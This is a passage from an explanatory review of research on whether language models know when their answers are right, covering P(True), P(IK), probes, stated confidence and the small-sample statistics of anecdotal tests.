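In a second version, the prompt also shows five sampled answers before asking about one of them. In the paper's example, the question is "Who was the third president of the United States?", two of the five samples are Thomas Jefferson, and the model has to rate the answer James Monroe. P(True) in this version partly reflects agreement among the samples, since the model can see which answers recur.

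Kadavath and colleagues tried both versions on trivia questions (TriviaQA), arithmetic, predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and short programming problems (HumanEval). Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. The five samples helped a lot on short answers and less on mathematics and code. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so any share measured on it has a standard error of up to 4 percentage points.

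Calibration again depended on the prompt. P(True) was reasonably calibrated when the prompt included 20 solved examples from the same task, but poorly calibrated without them. In that case, almost every arithmetic answer, right or wrong, got a P(True) above 0.5.

Further training as an assistant makes calibration worse. The 2022 paper found this in a brief test, although one fixed adjustment to the probabilities reversed most of the decline. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared pretrained and assistant versions of six recent open models on MMLU, asking for P(True) on every answer option. The average ECE was 0.10 for the pretrained versions and 0.29 for the assistants in their normal chat format. The assistants' P(True) for an answer was also about 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as their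 own reply than when the user proposed it.

The 2022 evidence supported the calibration claim for large pretrained models that were given a favourable format and examples of the task. Later work has narrowed the claim considerably, because most people use assistants and ask questions without providing 20 solved examples.

### P(IK): predicting before answering

P(IK) stands for the probability that "I know", and it belongs to a question, not to an answer. The researchers trained models to produce it as follows:

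1. Sample 30 answers to each question and grade them.
2. Add a new output to the model, which reads the activations at the last token of the question and returns a number between 0 and 1.
3. Train the whole model so that this number predicts the grades. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the question appears 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", so the best prediction is 2/3.

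The new output works like a probe, except that training it also changes the underlying model. After training on TriviaQA, the 52-billion-parameter model was very well calibrated on new TriviaQA questions. Other tasks, including a set of GitHub programming problems with 2,000 held-out functions, were a harder test. The table compares this model with a second version trained on the first four tasks listed.

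| Test | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

For both scores, a question counted as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right. This makes the Brier scores a little harsh. If 60% of the answers to a question were right, a P(IK) of 0.6 would be exactly correct, but the label is 1, so the squared error is 0.16.

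All the AUROCs in the first column of scores are above 0.5, so a model trained only on trivia had some information about which problems it could solve in arithmetic and code. The amount varied greatly between tasks. On arithmetic, the model ranked the problems very well but gave inaccurate probabilities, which relabeling could fix. On LAMBADA, both the ranking and the probabilities were poor. Its Brier score of 0.431 there implies a reliability term of at least 0.18, or a typical gap of more than 40 percentage points between P(IK) and the actual success rate. P(IK) was low for nearly every passage, including those the model could complete.

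GSM8K is the only task that was new to both versions. Broader training raised AUROC on GSM8K from 0.624 to 0.752, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. A correction learned before the broader training would have made calibration worse after it.

P(IK) also changed with material in the prompt. It was 18% for the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, although the training had used only questions without added context. Correct hints raised P(IK) on GSM8K problems. Incorrect hints raised it less, and hints for a different problem lowered it.

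These results supported the information claim on every task. They supported the resolution claim on tasks like those in training, where an AUROC of 0.85 or more would help a user decide which answers to check. The AUROC of 0.606 on LAMBADA would help much less.

### What a trained predictor learns

P(IK) carried over to some tasks much better than to others, and the 2022 study could not determine what signal the models had learned to use. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, investigated this with ten small open-weight models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral. The models answered multiple-choice questions from science and medicine, plus arithmetic problems, without writing out their reasoning. As in the 2022 study, each model learned to predict, before answering, how likely it was to be right. The test questions came from topics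 left out of the training, such as philosophy in the science set and ophthalmology in the medicine set.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (r = 0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. The researchers then compared the trained confidence with two properties of the model's answers. Accuracy is the probability that the model assigns to the right option. Consistency is the extent to which the probability concentrates on any one option, right or wrong:

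consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. An invented example shows how the two can come apart:

| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Right option | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | A | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | B | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | A | 0.25 | 0 |

On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The other models mostly followed the same pattern.

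Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the test questions were from the training data. The arithmetic test set consisted of easy multiplications, and the training set contained easy additions and medium multiplications, so every test problem closely resembled problems in the training set. The medical test topics had no such close matches. Models trained on arithmetic also went back to tracking consistency when tested on science or medicine. During training, models began tracking consistency early. On science and medicine, they began tracking accuracy later, and only on the training questions.

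This explains why consistent errors go undetected. The formula for consistency doesn't depend on which option is right, so the first two rows of the table get the same value. A predictor that relies on consistency must give them the same confidence, and no relabeling can separate them afterwards. It still does well on average, because a competent model that consistently chooses one option is usually right. But when a model has learned something false, its wrong answers can be as consistent as its correct ones. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence was far too high on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. Its confidence never fell below the 25% expected from guessing, although its true accuracy often did.

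Such errors can be common on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured how often a model's repeated answers to the same question agreed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 had an average agreement of 0.89. When agreement was at least 0.8, its majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Stated confidence may have a similar weakness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that a model's stated confidence matched its choice to keep an answer or abstain better than whether the answer was right.

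The evidence that distance is what matters is less broad than one would expect from 38,581 test questions. Of these, 24,000 were arithmetic, the only subject where confidence tracked accuracy on new questions. Some other difference between arithmetic and the science and medicine questions could explain that result. However, models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency even when tested on arithmetic, which counts against that explanation.

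### Does a model predict itself better than it predicts another model?

A good P(IK) might reflect only how hard a question is for anyone, so Kadavath and colleagues ran two experiments to check. Both used a pair of models, A and B, with 12 billion parameters each and the same architecture but different training text. One was trained on four passes through a high-quality collection, and the other on one pass through it, mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text.

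In the first experiment, each model learned to predict its own results on TriviaQA. The researchers then picked out the test questions that only one of the two models answered correctly and compared the average P(IK):

| Questions | Average P(IK) of A | Average P(IK) of B |
|---|---|---|
| 650 that only A got right | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that only B got right | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model's P(IK) averaged about 6 percentage points higher on the questions that it alone could answer. The paper gives no error bars, but P(IK) lies between 0 and 1, so with these averages its standard deviation is at most about 0.5, and the standard error of each difference is at most 0.026. The differences, 0.055 and 0.068, are therefore more than two standard errors. With a more realistic standard deviation of 0.25, they would be more than four standard errors.

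So the gap is unlikely to be luck, and because it runs in opposite directions for the two models, it can't be explained by some questions being harder for both. But each model had trained on its own grades. If A was good at geography and B at music, each could have learned this from its grades, and so could any outsider who saw them. Yax and colleagues call judging from such a record third-person metacognition, in contrast to reading a signal from the model's own state.

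The second experiment separates the two. The researchers trained both models on A's grades and, separately, both on B's grades. Now the two predictors of each model have seen the same record, and only one of them is built on the model whose answers it predicts. The AUROCs were:

| | Predicting A | Predicting B |
|---|---|---|
| Built on A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| Built on B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

B predicted itself better than A predicted B, by 0.026, but A had no advantage in predicting itself. B may be a slightly better predictor in general, which would add to its advantage in the right-hand column and cancel A's in the left. Averaging the two columns removes any general difference and leaves an advantage for self-prediction of about 0.013.

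How large a gap would support the own-state claim? A standard approximation puts the standard error of an AUROC near 0.86 at about 0.37/√n, if known and unknown questions are equally common. The two models disagreed on 1,476 questions. If that was about a fifth of the test set, the rate that Ashuach and colleagues found for factual questions, there were about 7,400 questions in all, and the standard error of each AUROC was about 0.004. The gap in a single column would then have to exceed roughly 0.012, and the average over both columns roughly 0.009. (Testing both predictors on the same questions makes these thresholds somewhat too strict.)

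By that standard, the average of 0.013 barely passes and the left-hand column fails. The calculation also accounts only for chance in which questions were chosen. Training the same model twice gives slightly different predictors, and each of the four AUROCs comes from only one predictor. A convincing result would need an advantage of at least 0.01 that holds across repeated training runs and appears in several pairs of models.

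Later studies have supplied more pairs. Xiao and colleagues concluded that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness, and their headline accuracies show no advantage. The AUROCs from the same experiments are less clear-cut:

| Pair | Advantage predicting the first | Advantage predicting the second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, Llama3-70B | +0.031 | −0.006 | +0.013 |
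| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B | −0.007 | +0.025 | +0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B | −0.032 | +0.042 | +0.005 |

The average for the first pair is the same as in 2022. But with about 3,500 test questions, its standard error is roughly 0.009, so the result is compatible with no advantage or with one twice the size measured. The three pairs together provide little more evidence than one, because they share the same questions. Xiao and colleagues were right that a model's advantage over others is small and unreliable, but their data can't show that it is zero.

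Another model's greater capability can easily outweigh an advantage of this size. When Xiao and colleagues showed untrained models the answers as well, Qwen3-8B judged Mistral-7B's answers with an AUROC of 0.844, while Mistral-7B scored 0.633 on its own answers. Kadavath and colleagues had also found, using P(True), that larger models were better at judging the answers of smaller ones. These results provide little evidence about the own-state claim, since a stronger model may simply know the right answer, but they matter to anyone choosing a system to check answers.

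The probes of Ashuach and colleagues give the best evidence for model-specific information, but they also suggest that there is little of it. On questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, where two models disagreed, probes on a model's own activations beat probes on the other model's by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. The published figures imply that the probes on a model's own activations reached AUROCs of only about 0.49 to 0.57 on those questions, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

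The result for stated confidence in more recent models is more negative. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to say yes or no to whether they could solve each problem in six benchmarks. For every pair of models, they took the problems where one said yes and the other no, and checked whether the one that said yes did better. It did only slightly better, and the difference disappeared once they accounted for some models being better overall. The apparent exception was mathematics, where the reasoning models were working out the problem before saying whether they could solve it. Yes-or-no answers are a coarse measure and could miss an advantage as small as the one in 2022.

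*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour on related questions more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. This suggests that the model knows something about how it behaves, but not that it knows whether its answers are right. On correctness, the 2022 study found a hint of the fourth claim, and four years of further work have neither confirmed a general ability nor ruled out a small effect.

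## A 2026 audit: low calibration error with little resolution

Ghosh and colleagues compared three kinds of confidence (stated confidence, sampling agreement and a probe), while most studies of self-knowledge examine one or two. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on six question sets. Three sets require recalling facts: PopQA questions about popular subjects, PopQA questions about obscure ones, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions written to be hard. The other three require reasoning: GSM8K, and the easy and hard levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set, which the paper calls cells, had 500 questions: 300 for training the probes, 100 for calibration and 100 for testing.

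The researchers fixed five hypotheses in advance, with a pass rule for each. With 30 cells and three signals, some of the many possible comparisons would look impressive by luck. Two hypotheses failed, a third found no support, and a fourth found partial support. They could not test the fifth, a comparison of the pretrained and assistant versions of the largest model, because the pretrained version used only two of the five available confidence labels. A human check of 200 of the grading software's grades confirmed 195. The other five were correct mathematics answers that the software had rejected over formatting.

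### Three signals on the same 842 questions

One of the failed hypotheses was that sampling agreement would be the best calibrated signal and stated confidence the worst. Over all the available test answers, the three signals had ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to rank. But each signal was missing for different questions, so Ghosh and colleagues also compared the signals on the 842 test questions that had all three. The models got 28.15% of these right, which makes the uncertainty term 0.2815 × 0.7185 = 0.2023.

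| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score, published | Brier score, from the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.1713 | 0.1724 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.1524 | 0.1529 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.1465 | 0.1466 |

The last column is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. It differs slightly from the published scores because the terms come from ten bins and ignore differences in confidence within a bin. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports discrepancies of 0.003 to 0.006 for the same reason.

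Stated confidence has half the ECE of sampling agreement but the worst Brier score of the three. A constant forecast of 0.2815 would have a Brier score of 0.2023. Stated confidence improves on that by only 0.031, and sampling agreement by 0.056.

Chance alone could explain the reliability terms for stated confidence and the probe. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with ten evenly spread levels would average 1.675/842 ≈ 0.0020 on this many answers, with a standard deviation of about 0.0010. Both terms are close to that average, so the data show no miscalibration in either method. The term for sampling agreement is about six standard deviations above the average, so that method is miscalibrated. One plausible cause is that ten samples give only a coarse score, which is often near 0 or 1.

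ECE has a similar floor. A probe from Xi and colleagues had an ECE of 0.015 on 10,000 answers, but its ECE ranged from 0.028 to 0.053 on random subsets of 500. An ECE of 0.033 on 842 answers is therefore about what a very well calibrated signal would show.

The difference in resolution is harder to explain by chance. By Siegert's formulas, model B's resolution of 0.04 from 100 answers had a standard deviation of 0.016. With 842 answers, that would shrink to about 0.0055, and the difference between two such estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.008. The observed difference is 0.032, about four times that. Several models probably answered the same questions, which makes the true uncertainty somewhat larger, but the difference is large enough to allow for this.

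### Where the low calibration error came from

The models overstated their confidence when asked for a number from 0 to 100. They gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, although they got only 28% of the matched questions right. The matched comparison used a different format, in which the model chose one of five labels from CERTAIN to NO_IDEA. The researchers converted each label to a fixed probability, then recalibrated these probabilities separately in each cell.

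Recalibration of this kind can give even a useless signal a low ECE by moving every confidence close to the cell's base rate. In 9 of the 10 cells in the matched comparison, recalibrated stated confidence never exceeded 0.5, which suggests that something like this happened here. The low ECE is therefore evidence that the correction worked, but it is little evidence about the models.

The resolution of 0.032 may be inflated, because the comparison pools cells of different difficulty. If half the questions came from a cell where the model gets 46% right and half from a cell where it gets 10% right, a forecaster that always stated the cell's base rate would have a resolution of 0.18² ≈ 0.032. That matches stated confidence in the audit, yet the forecaster would not separate any two questions in the same cell. The real cells did differ a lot in difficulty. Recalibration raised the correlation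 between stated confidence and the probe from 0.09 to 0.83, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute mostly to these differences. Since pooling can inflate the resolution of all three signals in this way, the gaps between them are more informative than the individual values.

Recalibration also made overconfident models appear underconfident. Ghosh and colleagues used 0.5 as the dividing line between low and high values, and found 86 questions with low stated confidence and high sampling agreement, but only 9 with the reverse. They point out that this apparent excess of hedging is largely an artefact of the dividing line, since the recalibrated values were almost all below 0.5.

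The matched questions come from only 10 of the 30 cells. Each of the other 20 dropped out because one of its signals was unusable. Since they did not drop out at random, the comparison may not hold for them.

### Three ways of asking for confidence

The other failed hypothesis was that stated confidence would be stable across formats. Besides asking for a number from 0 to 100 and one of the five labels, the researchers gave each model a choice between answering and passing. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and a pass scored 0. At confidence p, the expected score for answering is p − 2(1 − p), which is above zero when p is above 2/3, so a model should answer when its confidence is above that threshold.

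If all three formats measure the same thing, they should rank the questions in a similar order. The pass rule required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between every pair:

| Pair of formats | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.13 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.07 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.25 |

The models' stated confidence often conflicted with their choice to answer or pass. When a model stated a confidence of 90 or more, it still passed 26.8% of the time, although answering at 90% confidence has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points.

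Correlations this low make any claim based on one prompt fragile. Suppose the number and the label both measure the same underlying confidence, with unrelated errors. The correlation between them is then the product of their correlations with that confidence. For the product to be 0.13, at least one of them must correlate with the underlying confidence at about 0.36 (the square root of 0.13) or less. A researcher who tried only one format couldn't tell whether it was the better one. A high AUROC might not hold for other prompts, and a low one would not prove that the model lacks the information.

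This was a hard test, though, because most of the numbers were crowded at the top of the scale, which left little variation for a rank correlation to measure. The answer-or-pass choice also has only two values, so its correlation with a finely graded scale could not exceed about 0.87.

Larger models have been much more consistent under milder changes of format. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from 1 to 10 with ten matching phrases, such as "to a moderate extent". It measured absolute agreement, partly because ties make rank correlations unreliable. Agreement on confidence was 0.95 for GPT 5.2 mini, 0.94 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.78 for Llama 3.3 70B. In *Look It Up* (2025), answers to two wordings of the confidence request correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 questions. Neither comparison included a decision with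 something at stake, which is where the Qwen2.5 models were least consistent. The evidence of severe instability comes from small models and very different formats, so it would be wrong to assume that the strongest models are just as unstable.

### Answers pile up at a few round numbers

The crowding at the top of the scale also occurs in larger models. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions from MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 42% of questions and was right on 85% of those. Gemini gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those, compared with 78% of all questions, so a confidence of 100 gave users almost no information about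 whether that answer was right.

Clustering leaves most of the bins in an ECE calculation nearly empty and limits a user's choice of threshold. If 68% of the answers have a confidence of 100, no threshold can pick out the safest 30%. Resolution can still be good, though. Model B, in the weather forecasting example, used only two values and separated its answers well.

Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, which is hard to interpret without separate results for each of the three question sets. On a single set with the shares above, the highest possible AUROC would be about 0.57, because so many wrong answers are tied with right ones at 100. Averaging over the three sets may explain part of the difference.

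Every model's confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly better, relative to its performance on the task, on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. The measure of this separation rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. Other ranges worked less well. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models' ratings stayed near the top instead of spreading out, and the models still favored round numbers even on unusual ranges such as 0 to 73. This suggests that stated confidence depends partly on which numbers a model tends to write, as well as on any information the model has about whether its answer is right.

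### Predicting from the question alone

The partly supported hypothesis concerned probes trained on the model's activations before it began to answer. Ghosh and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and trained the probes to predict whether those answers would disagree more than usual for the cell. For factual questions, the probes became informative (an AUROC of at least 0.65 at two successive depths) after about 7% of the model's layers on average, compared with 28% for reasoning questions. In 9 of 11 factual cells, this happened in the first or second layer. This result alone does not show that the model's earliest layers encode whether it knows a fact.

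To check this, the researchers trained a second classifier on the text of the questions, without access to the model's activations. It used TF-IDF, which represents each question by how often each word occurs in it, with less weight for words that are common across the whole set. The classifier learns only which words tend to go with disagreement. If a model's answers usually agree on questions about capitals and vary on questions about film directors, the words "capital" and "director" are enough to make good predictions.

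In 9 of the 11 factual cells, the early-layer probe did not beat this classifier. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on popular PopQA subjects, the probe's AUROC was 0.80 and the classifier's was 0.84. The early signal is therefore not evidence of self-knowledge, because the first layers contain information about the question's words, and those words alone predict just as well.

This does not rule out self-knowledge. At the best layer, the probe beat the classifier in all 11 factual cells, by 0.07 on average. That margin is uncertain because the researchers picked the best of 21 depths using about 100 questions per cell, and an AUROC from 100 questions has a standard error of about 0.04. The words were much less useful on GSM8K, where the classifier's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.63, while the early probes reached 0.66 to 0.72. But a probe can beat a word count just by using a more sophisticated measure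 of problem difficulty.

Other studies have run similar checks on probes that predict correctness itself, with mixed results. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared each probe with the strongest of four baselines that used only features of the question, such as its words, length, subject and expected difficulty. On 784 questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B was at most 3 percentage points more accurate than the baseline, a difference within the noise. The probe for Llama 3.2 3B was 21 to 25 points more accurate than the baseline on samples from PopQA and TriviaQA. It also kept most of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when Kazei trained it on one question set and tested it on another, which is hard to explain by subject matter. Llama's developers had trained it to decline questions that it tended to answer confidently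 and wrongly, and Kazei found no equivalent in the reports on the other models. This training may explain the difference, although each Llama result comes from a single run, graded by a small Qwen model.

The visible answer can also provide a shortcut. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a baseline using ten simple features of the answer's text did at least as well as probes when the model wrote its answers freely.

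A stricter test compares right and wrong attempts at the same question, so that features of the question cannot help. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations alone had an AUROC of 0.683 across different questions, and question features combined with token probabilities had 0.681. On 73 pairs of attempts at the same question, activations reached 0.740, while the baseline was right about 52% of the time, close to chance. The interval for the 0.740 is 0.636 to 0.831, so the advantage is probably real but its size is unclear. Xi and colleagues found a weaker signal on factual questions. Their probes had AUROCs of about 0.65 and 0.64 within questions, much lower than across questions, and choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as a majority vote. They conclude that the probe mainly identifies which questions the model knows.

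### Does the pattern hold in other studies?

Three other studies from 2026 report reliability and resolution separately. Xi and colleagues tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on four sets of factual questions. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) tested Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 10,705 questions. Nearly all came from SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage the model has just read. In both studies, the probes learned to predict whether an answer was right. The last column below shows resolution as a share of the uncertainty term, to allow for differences in base rate.

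| Model and questions | Signal | Reliability | Resolution | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | Stated confidence | 0.052 | 0.059 | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | Probe | 0.001 | 0.116 | 59% |
| Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions | Stated confidence | 0.297 | 0.040 | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions | Probe | 0.000 | 0.098 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B, mostly SQuAD | Stated confidence | 0.006 | 0.012 | 8% |
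| Gemma 2 2B, mostly SQuAD | Probe | 0.07 | 0.064 | 40% |

In the audit, the shares were 16% for stated confidence, 25% for the probe and 31% for sampling agreement. The low resolution of stated confidence recurs in both studies, and in all eight combinations of model and question set that Xi and colleagues tested, it was lower than the probe's. (On SimpleQA, where the models got about 7% right, neither signal had much.)

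The low calibration error recurs only for Gemma. Xi and colleagues did not correct stated confidence in this comparison, and its reliability term ranged from 0.052 to 0.612. They also tried a correction like the audit's, fitted on TriviaQA. It reduced Qwen's ECE from 0.178 to 0.013 on new TriviaQA questions, but left an average ECE of 0.274 on the other three sets. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this problem by recalibrating within each cell, which a user cannot do without knowing what questions to expect.

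Gemma's stated confidence had a low ECE of 0.07 without any correction, probably because the questions were easy. The model got about 81% of them right, and it tends to state high confidence whatever the question. Such a model looks well calibrated only on an easy test. Qwen was badly calibrated on the harder test because its accuracy fell from 73% on TriviaQA to 7% on SimpleQA, while its average stated confidence, judging from the ECEs, fell only from about 0.9 to about 0.7.

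Alves and Vermeersch measured how low resolution limits the practical use of confidence scores. They wanted to accept answers above a confidence threshold without human review, while keeping at least 95% of the accepted answers correct. With the probe, they could accept 62% of all answers. With stated confidence, which took only eight different values, no threshold met the target. Yet the probe's ECE was three times higher, at 0.22 against 0.07. A simple rescaling reduced the probe's ECE to 0.006 and its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09. The Brier score for stated confidence remained at 0.15 after rescaling, barely better than a constant forecast. These results come from one small model, and the probe's advantage shrank on new question sets. On those sets, they could accept only 21% of answers with the probe at the same target, even with a threshold chosen on the same sets.

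Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested a wider range of models, twelve in all, on 38 tasks from coding to moral judgement. After each answer, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, along with other qualities such as how much effort the task took and how pleasant it was. The researchers rescaled each rating to run from 0 to 1 and treated it as a forecast of success. For GPT 5.2 mini on the easier tasks, pleasantness was better calibrated than confidence, with a reliability term of 0.005 compared with 0.013, but it had much less resolution, 0.004 compared with 0.018. The researchers attribute the good calibration to the pleasantness ratings staying near the middle of the scale whether the answer was right or wrong.

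On the harder tasks, GPT 5.2 mini's effort ratings, reversed so that low effort predicts success, did better than its confidence ratings on both terms. Their reliability term was 0.088, compared with 0.150 for confidence, and their resolution was 0.070, compared with 0.043. Asking a model about something other than confidence may therefore predict its success better. However, the scores pool very different tasks, so part of the resolution may come from recognising that some kinds of task are harder, as with the pooled cells in the audit. The effort ratings remained predictive after the researchers controlled for outside ratings of difficulty, which suggests that they carry some further information. That information may not be specific to the model, since a task can be hard for language models in general without looking hard to an outside rater.

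## Anecdotes: three birthdays and a thirty-question self-test

Most people judge what a chatbot knows about itself from a screenshot, a blog post or a few questions of their own, which amounts to far fewer questions than the studies above used. Such limited evidence can support some conclusions, but they are narrower than they seem.

### Three wrong birthdays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) begin *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with a test of DeepSeek-V3, a large open model. They asked it for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond with the day and month "if you know". In three attempts in May 2025, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

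This is enough to refute a universal claim. If the model always declined when it didn't know, it would not have given a wrong date even once. For anything weaker than "always", the number of attempts matters. Suppose the model gives a wrong date with probability p each time it gets this question, so that three wrong dates in a row have probability p³. The smallest p that would produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

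p³ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.37

This is the one-sided 95% lower bound on the failure rate. The true rate may be close to 100%, but a model that got the date wrong only half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row.

More attempts at the birthday question would raise the bound for that question only. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. That puts its failure rate on the spelling question above 0.05^(1/10), or 74%. The three birthday attempts all used the same question, so they are a sample of one as evidence about questions in general. If Kalai had drawn that question at random from a long list, the failure would show only that the model fails on at least 5% of the list.

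Kalai's birthday illustrates two of the paper's arguments. One is that pretrained models must make errors on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The other is that grading rewards guessing. The question was also not chosen at random, so it can't be used to estimate how often models bluff.

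The example also doesn't show that the model had no information about whether it knew the answer, only that it failed to abstain. Its three replies gave three different dates, the lowest agreement possible, so a user who asked again would have had a clear warning.

### Five right out of five

*How Well Do I Know What I Know?* is a blog post written in the voice of Claude, Anthropic's model. It reports a test in which three versions of Claude answered 30 tricky questions in six domains and gave a confidence level for each answer. Haiku, the smallest version, got 24 right, Sonnet got 28 and Opus got 29. The published percentages imply five questions per domain, and Sonnet got every question right in five of the six domains.

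The usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero when the observed accuracy p is 1, so the 95% interval for a perfect score runs from 100% to 100%, however few questions were asked. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using this formula for small tests. One alternative is the exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934. Its lower end is the accuracy at which a score at least as high as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the accuracy at which a score at least as low would have that probability. For five right out of five, the lower end is the accuracy whose fifth power is 0.025, which is about 48%, and the upper end is 100%.

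| Score | Where it occurred | Exact 95% interval for true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Sonnet in five domains | 48% to 100% |
| 4 of 5 | Haiku in science | 28% to 99% |
| 3 of 5 | Haiku and Sonnet in geography | 15% to 95% |
| 2 of 5 | Haiku in estimation | 5% to 85% |
| 24 of 30 | Haiku overall | 61% to 92% |
| 28 of 30 | Sonnet overall | 78% to 99% |

These intervals are two-sided, with 2.5% at each end, while the 37% lower limit for the birthdays puts the whole 5% at one end. The two-sided limit would be 29%. Exact intervals also tend to be wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, which puts the lower limit for five out of five at 57%, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which puts it at 54%. With any of the three methods, a perfect score on five questions is compatible with getting nearly half of such questions wrong.

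Surgeons have the same problem when they report a series of operations without a disaster. If the risk is r per operation, the probability of n operations without a disaster is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is called the rule of three. After n tries without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury. The risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

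| Tries without a failure | Exact upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

The rule therefore works well with about 30 or more tries and is too pessimistic with fewer. A user who has seen a chatbot correctly say "I don't know" ten times out of ten can't rule out that it bluffs on a quarter of such questions.

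The blog post draws most of its lessons from differences between domains. It calls geography a blind spot, where the models are wrong without knowing it. Sonnet got three of the five geography questions right with an average confidence of 82%. But a model with an 82% chance of answering each question correctly would get three or fewer right 22% of the time. Haiku made three errors in estimation, two in geography and one in science. If Haiku were equally accurate in every domain, chance alone would spread six errors at least this unevenly about 12% of the time.

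The largest gap is in estimation, where Haiku got two of the five questions right and Sonnet got all five. The models differed on three questions, and if they were equally good, all three would favour the same model a quarter of the time. Larger models probably are better at estimation, but this result is too weak to show it.

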